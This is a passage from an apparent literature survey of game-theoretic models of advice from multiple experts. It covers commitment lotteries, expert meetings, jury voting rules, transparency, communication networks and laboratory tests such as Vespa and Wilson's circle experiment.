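Chen's senders all share the same preferences and have the same kind of signal. In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl instead give each sender a different piece of information whose meaning depends on the others' pieces. These senders reveal nothing to a single decision-maker, but they can reveal everything they know when there are several decision-makers.

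### What commitment adds

The manager could do much better if she could commit to a rule before the vote. When everyone agrees about what to do in each state, any fixed majority requirement short of unanimity would almost always give the right decision with enough voters. With middling acquisitions, every such rule gives the shareholders the decision they want rather than the one she wants. Chen shows that she can still get the decision she wants by randomising between two majority rules. One would produce that decision if the shareholders voted honestly. The other adds a second situation in which a single vote can change the outcome, which gives shareholders a reason to vote honestly.

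Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite also use random decisions in a paper on aggregating expert opinions, published in final form in 2009. As Valsecchi explains, the decision-maker commits to a method of eliciting opinions in which no single expert expects to change the outcome much by lying. She has to depart only slightly from the decisions she would like to make when the experts' signals are very precise, or when there are many experts with less precise signals.

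A simple example shows why a small departure can be enough. A project is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of 101 experts has a signal that is 80% accurate. The decision-maker wants to spend 1 on a good project and 0 on a bad one, while every expert wants her to spend 1 more than that in either case. Each person's loss is the square of the gap between what she spends and what that person wants her to spend. If she followed the majority, an expert with a bad signal would say "good". His answer would matter only when the other 100 were tied, and he would then prefer that she spend 1 rather than 0.

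So she announces that in one case in a million she will pick an expert at random and spend what he would want based on his report alone. He wants 2 for a good project and 1 for a bad one, and his signal is wrong 20% of the time, so she will spend 1.8 if he says "good" and 1.2 if he says "bad". In all other cases she follows the majority. An expert with a bad signal has about one chance in 100 million of being picked, and if he is picked, he does better by having told the truth. Otherwise his report matters only if the other hundred experts are tied, and the chance of that is less than one in 60 billion. He therefore does best by being honest, and the announcement leaves her almost no worse off.

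The decision maker has to commit to the lottery, because when it picks an expert, she would rather follow the majority as usual. The scheme also works only when there are just a few possible decisions. In the poll, every answer moves the action a little, so the temptation to lie shrinks no faster than an individual's chance of being picked, and a very rare lottery would not deter anyone from lying.

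### Many experts who all know the state

In *Asymptotic full revelation in cheap talk with many senders*, Rubanov (2025) describes an equilibrium that, without any commitment, approaches full revelation exponentially fast as the number of senders, n, grows. The loss in an honest poll falls only in proportion to 1/(n + 2). The senders' biases can point in any direction and be comparable in size to the whole range of states. The equilibrium also holds under replacement noise, and each sender needs only two messages.

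Three experts who know the state are enough to show how yes-or-no answers can do so much. Suppose their biases are at most 1/16 in either direction, and they answer according to this code:

| State | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/8 | no | no | no |
| 1/8 to 2/8 | no | yes | yes |
| 2/8 to 3/8 | yes | no | yes |
| 3/8 to 4/8 | yes | yes | no |
| 4/8 to 5/8 | no | no | yes |
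| 5/8 to 6/8 | no | yes | no |
| 6/8 to 7/8 | yes | no | no |
| 7/8 to 1 | yes | yes | yes |

The decision-maker chooses the midpoint of the interval that the answers identify. States in the lower half have an even number of yeses and states in the upper half have an odd number, so one false answer always sends her to the wrong half. In state 0.3, she chooses 0.3125 if every expert tells the truth. If expert 1 lies, she chooses 0.5625, and if either of the others lies instead, she chooses a higher number still, so an expert who wants 0.3625 does better to tell the truth.

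Every combination of answers describes a possible state, so off-path beliefs don't matter, as in Ambrus and Lu's block construction. Her expected loss is 0.0013, compared with 0.020 with one expert whose bias is 1/16. Each additional expert doubles the number of combinations, so accuracy can improve exponentially.

The code works because each expert knows which interval contains the state and can predict what the other two will say. A poll respondent whose only evidence is a single "yes" or "no" can't know the interval or predict what the others will say.

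## Experts who confer before they advise, 2000–2007 and after

Experts who each hold one piece of evidence can learn what the others know by talking before they report. The decision-maker can often decide whether they talk first by calling a meeting or asking for separate reports. A meeting lets the experts combine their evidence, but it also lets them agree on what to tell her.

### Separate reports, one meeting or small groups

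In *Eliciting Information From Multiple Experts* (1999, final version 2002), Wolinsky asks which arrangement draws the most information from experts who share a bias. Each expert has one piece of evidence, favourable or unfavourable to a project. An expert with favourable evidence can either prove that he has it or hide it.

For example, suppose four engineers each run one test, which is equally likely to turn out favourable or unfavourable. If S tests are favourable, the project is worth S − 1.5 to the decision-maker and S − 2.6 to each engineer. Everyone gets zero if she doesn't go ahead. She therefore wants to go ahead if at least two tests are favourable, while the engineers want at least three.

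If the engineers report separately, an engineer with a favourable test should consider that his report changes her decision only if she would otherwise reject the project, which means she expects at most 1.5 favourable tests without his. Adding his own brings the expected total to at most 2.5, which is too low for him to want the project to go ahead. He therefore hides his result, and so do the others. She learns nothing and goes ahead, because two tests are favourable on average.

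If all four experts meet, they recommend the project when at least three tests are favourable. The decision maker follows their recommendation, because when they advise against the project, only 1.45 tests are favourable on average.

Now suppose she puts them in two separate pairs. Each pair says "yes" if both its tests are favourable, and she goes ahead if either pair says "yes". A pair's report matters only if the other pair has said "no", in which case the other pair averages 2/3 of a favourable test. A pair with two favourable tests therefore expects 2.67 favourable tests in total, just enough to want the project, and honestly says "yes". A pair with only one expects 1.67 and says "no". If both pairs say "no", she expects 1.33 and rejects the project.

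Pairs can succeed when individuals fail because a pair has more evidence. One engineer's report can raise the expected total by at most 1, which is less than the 1.1 gap between the engineers' standard and the decision maker's. A pair's "yes" raises the expected total from 1.33 to 2.67, which is above both standards.

She also does better when the experts confer in pairs than when they all meet. When exactly two tests are favourable and both belong to the same pair, that pair says "yes" without knowing that the other pair has no favourable tests. In a full meeting, the experts would have known this and stopped the project.

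| How the engineers report | When she goes ahead | Her expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | Always | 0.50 |
| After a full meeting | At least three favourable tests | 0.53 |
| In two pairs | Two favourable tests in the same pair | 0.59 |
| Separately, if they can prove unfavourable results instead | At least two favourable tests | 0.72 |

The engineers prefer the full meeting, which gives each an expected gain of 0.19 instead of 0.11, so she has to stop one pair from conferring with another. The pairs also inform her only if the disagreement is moderate. If the engineers valued the project at S − 2.7, even a pair with two favourable tests would say "no", but the full meeting would still inform her.

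Wolinsky's general results follow the same pattern. Separate reports reveal nothing useful when the experts' preferences differ enough from the decision-maker's, but a full meeting reveals something, and restricting who talks to whom in the right way can reveal more. If the decision-maker can commit in advance to how she will use the reports, she can sometimes get her best outcome in all but one state.

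The last row of the table changes what the experts can prove. Cabau and Li (2022), in *Verifiability and effective persuasion*, show that separate reports can reveal everything if the experts can prove the evidence that supports their own bias. A cautious engineer with an unfavourable test will show it, so the decision-maker can infer that a cautious engineer who shows nothing has a favourable test, and can count the favourable tests exactly. Cabau and Li also find that the experts may prefer equilibria in which some of them disclose more than others, so they may not choose full revelation even when it is possible.

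### Talking before a vote

Unlike the engineers, who only advise, jurors decide by voting. Jurors who vote without talking may vote against their own evidence, because each considers what the others' votes would imply if his own were decisive. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds a nonbinding straw poll before the final vote.

In the earlier jury of twelve, where each signal is right 80% of the time and everyone wants to convict above a 90% probability of guilt, the jurors can learn from an honest poll how many signals point to guilt. They all want to convict if at least seven signals do and to acquit otherwise, so they vote unanimously. No juror has a reason to lie in the poll, because a lie could only change the verdict to one he likes less. Even when conviction requires a unanimous vote, the jury therefore makes as few errors as it would by voting honestly under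 the seven-vote rule.

The jurors don't need identical standards. The probability of guilt is 50% after six guilty signals out of twelve and 94% after seven. Jurors with standards anywhere between these figures agree on the verdict after every possible poll, so they can all be honest.

Coughlan shows that if a lone dissenter causes a mistrial instead of an acquittal, voting according to one's own signal is again an equilibrium under fairly general conditions. In both settings, he finds that unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

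Jurors stop reporting their signals honestly when they are known to disagree about how much evidence is enough to convict. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) describes three jurors, two of whom want to convict only if all three signals point to guilt, while the third needs at least one guilty signal. If the third juror has an innocent signal, his report matters only when both colleagues have guilty signals. He wants a conviction in that case, so he claims that his signal is guilty too. This happens under both majority rule and unanimity.

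### When jurors don't know one another's standards

Austen-Smith and Feddersen, whose paper was published in 2006, show that majority rule can restore honesty if the jurors' standards are private. Suppose each juror is equally likely to be cautious or lenient, and each signal is right 80% of the time. A lenient juror with an innocent signal is tempted to report guilt. Under majority rule, the lie changes the verdict in two situations:

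- Both colleagues are cautious and have guilty signals. The lie produces the conviction he wants. The probability of this is 4%.
- Both colleagues are lenient and have innocent signals. The lie makes them convict when even he would acquit. The probability of this is 13%.

The two mistakes cost him the same, so he tells the truth. In general, if q is the probability that a juror is cautious and p is the accuracy of the signals, a lenient juror is honest when

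((1 − q)/q)² ≥ p(1 − p) / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

The condition for a cautious juror with a guilty signal is the same, but with q and 1 − q swapped. If signals are 80% accurate, both types are honest when q is between about 0.36 and 0.64. More accurate signals widen this range, because a juror with an innocent signal then has more reason to expect innocent signals from the others.

Unanimity removes the risk that deters the lenient juror from lying. If he lies and the others turn out to have innocent signals, he can still block the conviction with his own vote. Since lying can only help him, he lies whatever the probabilities.

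Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that, in a committee of any size, fully honest debate is possible under unanimity only if the members are certain to agree on the decision whenever they have the same information. If they are, honest debate is possible under every voting rule. This contradicts the common view that requiring unanimity gives people the strongest reason to share what they know. It is also a reason not to make members declare their biases before a debate, because members who may disagree can be fully honest only if they don't know one another's biases.

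### Why the voting rule may stop mattering

Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, allow any form of discussion instead of a single straw poll. They prove that all voting rules then have the same set of equilibrium outcomes, except the two unanimity rules, one of which requires a unanimous vote to convict and the other a unanimous vote to acquit.

In the proof, the jurors first report what they know, their reports determine a verdict, and everyone then votes for it. Under any rule short of unanimity, a single dissenting vote changes nothing, so no juror gains by voting differently. Whether a juror wants to report honestly depends only on how the reports determine the verdict, not on how many votes the law requires.

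In one of their examples, four jurors have signals that are right 75% of the time. The first two want to convict if the probability of guilt is above 40%, and the other two if it is above 60%. One plan is to convict if at least two of the first three jurors have guilty signals. Without talk, the jurors can carry out this plan in equilibrium when two votes are enough to convict. The first three vote with their signals, and the fourth always votes to acquit.

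If conviction requires three votes, the same plan works only if the fourth juror always votes to convict. But when he has an innocent signal and his vote is decisive, the probability of guilt is only 50%, so he won't vote to convict. If the jurors can talk before voting, they can follow the plan under either rule. An impartial mediator could collect their signals and recommend the same vote to everyone. Gerardi and Yariv show that a single round of public discussion can replace the mediator.

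Every outcome possible under the unanimity rules is also possible under the other rules. The unanimity rules sometimes allow fewer outcomes, because a juror who dislikes the proposed verdict can block it.

The equivalence concerns which outcomes are possible in equilibrium, so juries under different rules may still reach different ones. Austen-Smith and Feddersen point out in *Deliberation and Voting Rules* that it also relies on votes that may seem implausible. Suppose nine jurors want to acquit, three want to convict, and none has any private information. All twelve voting to convict is an equilibrium under any rule short of unanimity, because no juror can change the result alone. But if jurors never vote against their own wishes, the defendant is convicted when conviction requires three votes or fewer, and acquitted otherwise.

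Gerardi and Yariv reply that their result still holds without such votes if the others' information could persuade each juror either way, and if each juror's own information sometimes matters. Jury selection is meant to remove people who could not be persuaded, but many political committees would not meet these conditions.

Laboratory experiments give the result some support. According to Saral (2022), Goeree and Yariv found in 2011 that free communication largely removes the differences between voting rules, because groups can talk until they agree. In Saral's own experiment, where communication is costly, adding experts increases communication but doesn't necessarily make decisions more efficient.

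### Experts who already know everything

Experts who all know the exact state have no evidence to pool, so a private conversation can only help them coordinate what they say. The full-revelation results on one issue and on several, the block code, and Rubanov's code guarantee only that no expert gains by lying alone.

In a fully revealing equilibrium, two experts can bring about the action that is right for any state by both reporting as if that state were true. If they can make a binding agreement, they will lie this way whenever both prefer the action for some false state to the action for the real one. On a single issue, experts with opposing biases can never agree on such a lie, because one wants a higher action and the other a lower one, but experts with like biases usually can. On several issues with no limits on the state, experts can always agree on a lie unless their biases point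 in exactly opposite directions.

An informal agreement is harder to sustain, because each expert must want to keep his side of it:

| How she uses the reports | Can an informal deal mislead her? | Can a binding deal? |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the lower report, both biases upward | Yes | Yes |
| Punishes mismatches on one issue, opposing biases | No | No |
| Solves Battaglini's two equations for several issues | No | Yes |
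| Decodes Ambrus and Lu's block code, both biases upward | Yes | Yes |

Under the block code, experts can sustain an informal agreement to lie. Suppose the state is 0.437 and both experts have a bias of 0.04. If they report as if the state were 0.475, the decision-maker chooses 0.475 instead of 0.435, and both experts are better off. Neither then breaks the agreement, because doing so would move the action by at least 0.09. The same large jumps deter an expert from lying when the other reports truthfully.

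A decision-maker who relies on well-informed experts with similar biases should therefore keep them apart. She must also do this when reporting publicly in turn would let one expert back up another's exaggeration. But when the evidence is scattered among the experts, a meeting can give her information that none of them would reveal alone.

### Open and closed meetings

When experts meet before advising, the decision-maker must still choose whether to hear only their joint recommendation or see how each of them votes. Gradwohl and Feddersen, in *Persuasion and transparency*, find that if she can see each member's actions, the committee can't give her any useful information unless its preferences are close enough to hers. The reason is the same as with the engineers who report separately. Transparency helps if preferences are very close or if members can prove what they know.

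A second decision-maker can reverse this. Feddersen and Gradwohl describe two cities, each considering a solar plant. The cautious city manager builds only if the plant is at least 75% likely to be cost-effective, while the eager one builds if it is at least 25% likely. The experts want both cities to build if the likelihood is above 50%.

Suppose there are three experts, the plant initially has a 50% chance of being cost-effective, and each expert's signal is right 70% of the time. If only the cautious manager saw their votes, the vote of an expert with a bad signal would matter only when both others had good ones. The plant would then have a 70% chance of being cost-effective, which is enough for him but not for her, so he would vote for it despite his bad signal.

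With two managers, a false vote also matters when both other signals are bad, because it would persuade the eager manager to build a plant with only a 7% chance of being cost-effective. An expert with a bad signal thinks this case has a 37% chance, compared with 21% for the case where his lie helps, so he votes honestly if he cares equally about both cities.

The committee may still prefer secrecy. If it recommends the plant whenever at least two signals are good, a "yes" raises the probability to 78% and a "no" lowers it to 22%. Both managers follow the recommendation, so the experts get the decisions they want, but the managers would rather see the individual votes.

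When signals are right only 60% of the time, a joint "yes" raises the probability to just 65%, and the cautious manager ignores it. Three visible good votes raise it to 77%, so in this case the committee itself gains from openness. Feddersen and Gradwohl find the same pattern more generally, provided the experts vote simultaneously. If they speak in sequence, full honesty is again impossible.

### Experts who want to look competent

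Bag and Sharma (2016), in *Secret Sequential Advice*, study two experts who care about their reputations and advise in turn. If the public can see who recommended what, the second expert often repeats the first one's advice. Secrecy lets him disagree more often, and the resulting decisions are at least as good on average.

Bag and Sharma contrast this with two committee models from 2007. Levy found that secret votes make experts conform to existing opinion, while open votes often make them contrarian, and that secrecy can lead to better decisions when decisions must be unanimous. Visser and Swank favoured openness. In their model, the public never learns whether a project was a good idea and treats its adoption as a sign that the experts agreed. A secretive committee therefore has a reason to adopt bad projects to look competent. When the public later learns the truth, as in the other two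 models, agreement alone doesn't improve the experts' reputation.

Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov (2023) ask whether such experts should share information before advising. In an earlier version, they find that sharing helps when initial uncertainty is low and hurts when it is high.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose each expert recommends whichever answer he thinks more likely, and his evidence is right 80% of the time. If everyone initially gives answer A an 85% chance, an expert with evidence for B still thinks A more likely and recommends it. If two experts confer and learn that both have evidence for B, they recommend B. But if A starts at 60%, an expert who doesn't confer recommends whichever answer his evidence supports. Experts who confer and find that their evidence conflicts both recommend A, so the decision-maker can't tell whether their evidence conflicted or both had evidence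 for A.

*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2015) tested three levels of transparency in the laboratory, with committee members who cared about appearing competent. The results largely matched the model's predictions, and transparency reduced the use of members' information in both discussion and voting.

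## Networks of experts and decision-makers, 2010 onwards

In the models covered so far, the people who hold the evidence mostly advise one decision-maker or vote on a single decision. In many organisations, however, everyone holds some of the evidence and has a decision to make. The heads of a firm's divisions, for example, may each know something about next year's demand, and each sets a production plan. They can talk before they decide, and each chooses whom to tell the truth. Economists describe the outcome as a network, with an arrow from one person to another if the first reports honestly to the second.

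### Matching the state and each other

Hagenbach and Koessler (2010), in *Strategic Communication Networks*, study people who want their actions to fit both the facts and one another. Each of n people gets a private signal with two possible values, a distance Δ apart. The signals are independent, and the state θ is their sum. Person i chooses an action aᵢ and loses

(1 − α)(aᵢ − θ − bᵢ)² + α × the average of (aᵢ − aⱼ)² over everyone else

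The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about matching each other. Messages are private, so person i can tell the truth to some colleagues and lie to others.

Suppose he is meant to be honest with r listeners. He might lie to all of them or only to some, so Hagenbach and Koessler check every subgroup of r′ listeners, including the whole group. Honesty is an equilibrium if, for each subgroup, the gap between his bias and the subgroup's average bias is at most

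Δ(n − 1 + α)(n − 1 − αr′) / [2(n − 1)(n − 1 − αr)]

Suppose five division heads, A to E, have biases of 0, 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, with α = 1/2 and Δ = 0.11. The limit is then 0.062 for a sender's whole group of listeners and higher for smaller subgroups.

C can be honest with all four colleagues, because their average bias is 0.08, the same as C's. A false report to everyone would bring some colleagues' actions closer to C's but push others further away. A's colleagues all want higher actions than A does, so A would gain by understating the signal to all of them and can be honest only with B. Likewise, E can be honest only with D. B and D can each be honest with three people. Hagenbach and Koessler prove that whenever biases are evenly spaced and everyone's signal matters equally, people nearer the centre are honest with more people in the largest equilibrium networks.

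C could not be honest with A alone, because the gap of 0.08 exceeds 0.062. If only A hears C's signal, a lie moves A's action by about 0.06, which is small enough for C to gain from lying. If everyone hears the signal, each person responds to it more strongly because the others are responding too. The same lie then moves A's action by 0.11, which is too far for C to gain. Hagenbach and Koessler call this the mutual discipline of coordination.

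Telling one more person the truth benefits the sender and everyone who hears the signal. It hurts those who don't hear it, because the others now coordinate on information those people lack. The total gain is always larger than the total loss.

In this model, a sender's honesty does not depend on what others tell his listeners. The state is a sum of independent signals, so each signal moves a listener's action by the same amount regardless of how many other signals she has heard.

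### When the listener has other informants

*Strategic information transmission networks* (Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani, 2013) instead uses the poll model's signals, each of which is "high" with probability θ and "low" otherwise. Person i wants everyone's action, including his own, to be θ + bᵢ, and doesn't care about matching the others.

When messages are private, person i can tell person j the truth in equilibrium exactly when

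|bᵢ − bⱼ| ≤ 1 / (2(kⱼ + 3))

where kⱼ is the number of people who tell j the truth, including i. This is the limit for poll respondents, with the listener's own signal counted as one more honest answer.

A false report moves j's action by 1/(kⱼ + 3). As in a poll, each extra informant makes this shift smaller, so a liar has less reason to fear moving the action too far. Galeotti and colleagues call this a congestion effect. The largest gap that allows honesty is 0.125 with one informant, 0.100 with two, 0.083 with three and 0.071 with four.

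For the same five division heads, the table gives the most honest informants that each can have.

| Listener | Bias | Honest informants | Largest gap allowed | Listener's expected squared error about the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B, C | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| B | 0.04 | A, C, D | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| C | 0.08 | B, D and either A or E | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| D | 0.12 | B, C, E | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| E | 0.16 | C, D | 0.100 | 0.033 |

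Messages are truthful on thirteen of the twenty possible links. The errors add up to 0.150, compared with 0.278 if nobody talked and 0.119 if everybody told everybody the truth.

Suppose D is A's only informant. Their biases differ by 0.12, just within the limit of 0.125. If D's signal is "low" and D reports "high", A's action rises by 0.25. D wants it to rise by only 0.12, so the lie overshoots by 0.13 and leaves D slightly worse off. If B also starts telling A the truth, the same lie raises A's action by only 0.20. That overshoots by 0.08, so D gains by lying and no longer reports truthfully to A. B still does, because B's bias differs from A's by only 0.04.

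C can't get honest reports from both A and E for the same reason. Each has a bias that differs from C's by 0.08, which is acceptable with three informants but not with four. If C listens to A, B and D, then C is honest with E but E isn't honest with C. Galeotti and colleagues find this asymmetry more generally when biases are evenly spaced. Moderates have many colleagues with views close to their own, so they are well informed and an extremist's report would barely affect their decisions. Extremists have fewer such colleagues, so a moderate's report still matters to them.

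Central people thus inform more colleagues in both models. The reason in Hagenbach and Koessler's model is that a central sender has listeners on both sides, while in this one it is that extreme listeners have fewer informants.

### Private and public messages

If a sender has to give several people the same message, a lie moves all their actions in the same direction. He compares his bias with a weighted average of theirs, giving more weight to listeners who have fewer informants and so react more strongly. He is honest if twice the gap between his bias and that average is no larger than the average change a lie would cause in their actions, using the same weights.

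Suppose each division head can only make a public announcement to the other four. B, C and D can all be honest, but A and E can't join them. B now tells E the truth, which B would not do in private with a gap of 0.12. B would still like to lower E's action by understating the signal, but that would also lower the actions of A, C and D too far. A lacks this reason to be honest, because everyone else wants a higher action than A does.

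Private messages are slightly better here than public announcements, because they give thirteen honest links instead of twelve and the errors add up to 0.150 instead of 0.156.

When messages are public, adding an informant can also make another sender more willing to tell the truth, whereas in private communication it can only make the others less willing. In an example based on one by Galeotti and colleagues, a sender with a bias of 0 must send the same message to two listeners with biases of −1 and 1.4. If neither has another informant, they count equally and their average bias is 0.2. Twice that is more than the 0.25 by which he moves each action, so he lies. If someone else tells the listener with the bias of 1.4 the truth, she reacts less to the sender. Her bias then counts for less, and the weighted average falls to 0.07. Twice that is less than the 0.23 by which he now moves their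 actions on average, so he becomes honest.

### Like-minded camps

Suppose a group is split into two camps, one with eight members and the other with three. Members of the same camp share a bias and always tell each other the truth, and the two camps' biases are 0.06 apart. A member of the small camp hears from only two allies, so up to three members of the large camp can also tell her the truth in private. A member of the large camp already hears from seven allies. An eighth informant would need a bias within 0.045 of hers to be honest with her, so nobody in the small camp can be.

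Information therefore flows only from the large camp to the small one. Hagenbach and Koessler also find that members of the larger camp tell the truth to more outsiders, but in their model this is because more of a sender's listeners share his bias.

When the two camps are the same size, Galeotti and colleagues find that public and private messages do equally well if the disagreement is small. Public messages are better when it is moderate, and private messages are better when it is large. Two camps of three people illustrate the pattern:

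- With biases 0.1 apart, all six people can be honest in public. In private, nobody can be honest with the other camp.
- With biases 0.3 apart, nobody can be honest in public. In private, everyone can still be honest with allies.

Between these cases, a mix of group and private messages can do better than private or public messages alone. If the biases are 0.2 apart, each person can address both allies and one opponent together, and send any other messages privately. Everyone then hears from three honest informants, compared with two if all messages are private and at most one if all are public. Allies in the audience give the speaker a reason to be honest, but that reason is not enough if there are too many opponents.

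### Spreading honest messages evenly

In Galeotti and colleagues' model, each person's expected loss has two parts. One comes from differences in bias, which communication can't change. The other is the sum of everyone's errors about the state, which is the same for all of them. Before they see their signals, they therefore all rank the equilibria the same way.

A listener with k honest informants has an expected squared error of 1/(6(k + 3)). Each additional informant reduces this error by less than the one before, so a given number of honest messages reduces total error more when they are spread evenly among listeners. Galeotti and colleagues give an example with five people whose biases are evenly spaced, at most 1/28 apart. In one equilibrium, everyone tells the middle person the truth and nobody else learns anything. In another, the middle person tells three others the truth, and those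 are the only honest messages. The expected errors add up to 0.246 in the first equilibrium, with four honest messages, and 0.236 in the second, with three.

Everyone agrees on which equilibrium is best because each person cares equally about everyone's action. A division head who cared mostly about her own plan would prefer the network that informed her best. In Hagenbach and Koessler's model, people can disagree about networks even though they all want to coordinate, because those who do not hear a signal are worse off when more of the others hear it.

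### Fixed links, relays and costly communication

In both models, anyone can talk to anyone, and the network shows who is honest with whom. In an earlier version of their paper, Galeotti and colleagues let people send messages only along existing links.

*Who Says What*, a preprint by Bhowmik, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), also starts with a given network. Each person sees a number between 0 and 1, the state is the sum of these numbers, and people want to match their neighbours. If everyone is linked and reports publicly, each person reveals only which interval their number falls in, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. The number of intervals depends on the gap between a person's bias and the average bias of the others. For the five division heads, with equal weight on matching the state and matching each neighbour, the paper's formula gives at most two intervals for A and E and three for B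 and D. C can use any number of intervals.

Missing links can distort reports even when everyone has the same bias. Suppose three people form a star, with two outer members who talk only to the centre. If the centre believed an outer member's report, increasing the reported number by 1 would raise the centre's action by only 0.6, because the centre also wants to match the other outer member, who has not heard the report. Outer members therefore have a reason to exaggerate high numbers and understate low ones. Bhowmik and colleagues conclude that reports can remain vague in a star when they would be almost exact in a fully linked group.

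*Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) finds a case in which the network is easier to analyse because the game splits into separate games with one sender each. The network determines how far each sender wants to distort his opinion, and the distortion he wants is proportional to the opinion instead of constant.

In *Persuasion in Networks*, Squintani (2024) studies networks where evidence may have to pass through several people, who can hide it but not falsify it. The best network is a line with people in the order of their preferred actions. It is also stable, meaning that nobody wants to cut a link and no two people want to add one.

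The example of the division heads shows why the order matters. If A's evidence reaches C through B, it passes only through people who want C to choose a lower action. They will pass on evidence for a low action, so if nothing arrives, C can infer that the evidence pointed to a high one. If the evidence went through D instead and nothing arrived, C could not tell whether A had hidden evidence for a high action or D had hidden evidence for a low one. When people have no reason to hide anything and only the cost of links matters, a star does best in earlier network models because it keeps everyone close to everyone else.

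*Communication and Influence* studies costly communication rather than the temptation to lie. In its model, people choose how much to communicate, and these choices explain who influences whom.

Honest messages can still lead to worse decisions if some people have too large an audience. *The Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks* (2016) studies experts who privately advise uninformed voters when everyone wants the same outcome. Suppose three experts are each right 80% of the time, and four uninformed voters all follow the same expert. That expert controls five of the seven votes, so the group is right 80% of the time. If only the experts voted, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. No follower can improve the result by voting differently, because the expert and the other three followers would still form a majority.

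### Laboratory tests

In *Deception in Networks*, Rong and Houser (2016) tested whether people with different monetary incentives lie to each other in a network. Most messages between people with the same incentives were truthful, while people with different incentives often deceived each other. Rong and Houser suggest that firms could reduce deception between departments by giving them more similar incentives.

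These results agree with Galeotti and colleagues' theory, but nearly any model of cheap talk would predict more honesty between people who want the same thing. A sharper test would keep the biases fixed and add informants to see whether the original informants become less honest.

Social ties can make people less honest than they would be with monetary incentives alone. In *Money or friends*, Rong, Houser and Dai (2016) added group identities to an experiment of this kind. Without these identities, people who shared monetary incentives were more truthful with each other, as the model predicted. Sharing an identity did not make people more truthful, but having different identities made them less truthful. Committees with both monetary and social incentives were therefore truthful much less often than committees without group identities.

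## What people do in laboratory experiments, 2013–2025

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher draws the state at random, sets each person's bias through the payments, and records every message. Experiments can therefore show whether people reach the equilibria in which two experts reveal everything and, if they don't, whether the experts or the decision-makers are responsible. A researcher who studies Congress, by contrast, cannot see what a committee knew when it wrote a bill.

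In experiments with one expert, experts reveal less when their bias is larger, as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. But they tell the truth more often, and decision-makers trust them more, than in the model's most informative equilibrium. Researchers call this over-communication and often attribute it to a dislike of lying. Because the first expert already reveals more than predicted, a second has less to add than the theory suggests.

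### The same problem at three angles

In *Communication with multiple senders: An experiment*, Vespa and Wilson (2016) tested Battaglini's construction for several issues with 249 students at New York University. The state was a pair of angles in whole degrees, one on each of two circles, and all 129,600 possible pairs were equally likely. Two experts saw the state, and each recommended a pair of angles without seeing the other's recommendation. The decision-maker knew both experts' biases, saw both recommendations and then chose a pair of angles.

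The circles avoid a problem that Ambrus and Takahashi identified. States can be equally likely only if their range is limited, and on an ordinary limited range two reports can together imply a state outside it. On a circle, 370° is the same as 10°, so every pair of reports fits a possible state. Vespa and Wilson prove that full revelation is possible on the circles if neither bias is longer than about 100°.

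In the three main treatments, the two biases were at right angles to each other and each about 60° long. Only their directions changed, so the theory predicts that full revelation is equally possible in all three.

| Treatment | Expert 1's bias | Expert 2's bias | Efficiency, last five rounds | Decision-maker's average earnings, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | (0°, 60°) | (60°, 0°) | 77% | $15.19 |
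| Partly rotated | (−30°, 50°) | (50°, 30°) | 56% | $11.12 |
| Fully rotated | (−45°, 45°) | (45°, 45°) | 39% | $9.28 |

Efficiency is 100% if the decision-maker always chooses the exact state and 0% if she does no better than with babbling. She would earn $20 a round with full revelation and $5.86 with babbling.

In the unrotated treatment, decision-makers chose the exact state in 58 of their last 240 decisions, and many other choices were close to it. In the two rotated treatments, they chose the exact state in 1 of 665 decisions.

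### What the decision-makers missed

In the unrotated treatment, each expert is unbiased about one circle, so the decision-maker only has to follow his advice on that circle. In the fully rotated treatment, she has to combine the circles.

Suppose the state is (100°, 200°). Expert 1 wants a lower first angle and a higher second one, so he exaggerates each by 30° and recommends (70°, 230°). Expert 2 wants both angles higher, so he exaggerates each by 60° and recommends (160°, 260°).

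Expert 1 lowered one angle by as much as he raised the other, so his two angles still add up to the correct total, 300°. Expert 2 raised both angles equally, so his second angle is still 100° larger than his first, which is also correct. The only pair with that total and difference is (100°, 200°). Like Battaglini's decision-maker, the receiver can take from each expert the one quantity that his bias gives him no reason to distort.

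Participants didn't do this. In the two rotated treatments, a gap of one degree between the reports on one circle should have moved the decision on the other by about half a degree. Vespa and Wilson estimated effects close to zero. Participants treated the circles as two unrelated problems and used a rule of thumb on each:

- Where the experts had opposing biases, most decision-makers averaged the two reports, giving more weight to the less biased expert. With biases of −30° and 50°, the weights were typically close to 5/8 and 3/8. A small minority ignored the difference in bias and took a simple average.
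- Where both experts wanted a higher angle, a majority took the lower report and subtracted a fixed amount. They typically subtracted 20° to 30° when the smaller bias was 30°, and 40° to 50° when both biases were 45°. Most of the others averaged.

In the example, a decision-maker who followed these rules would choose 115° on the first circle, halfway between 70° and 160°. On the second, she would subtract 45° from 230° and choose 185°. She would be wrong by 15° on each, although the reports contain all the information she needs to choose correctly.

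These rules also explain the success of the unrotated treatment. When one expert has no bias on a circle, an average weighted by bias puts all the weight on him, as the equilibrium requires. Just over half the participants did this almost perfectly. They may have been applying the same rule as everyone else, which gives the right answer only in this treatment.

Decision-makers understood that biased experts exaggerate, since they adjusted their weights and discounts to the biases. But they didn't use an expert's report on one circle to judge how far he had exaggerated on the other. Vespa and Wilson compare this to facing a different pair of experts on each circle. The display doesn't seem to be the cause, because results were much the same when decision-makers chose a single point on a flat map. Sympathy for the experts doesn't seem to be the cause either, because in the last five rounds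 decision-makers responded to old reports whose senders no longer stood to gain.

The averaging rule also conflicts with the theory of a single issue. When two experts with opposing biases give reports as close as 0.6 and 0.5, full revelation requires the decision-maker to choose an action well outside the two reports. Most of Vespa and Wilson's participants instead chose an action between them, which gives the experts an incentive to lie.

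### How the experts exaggerated

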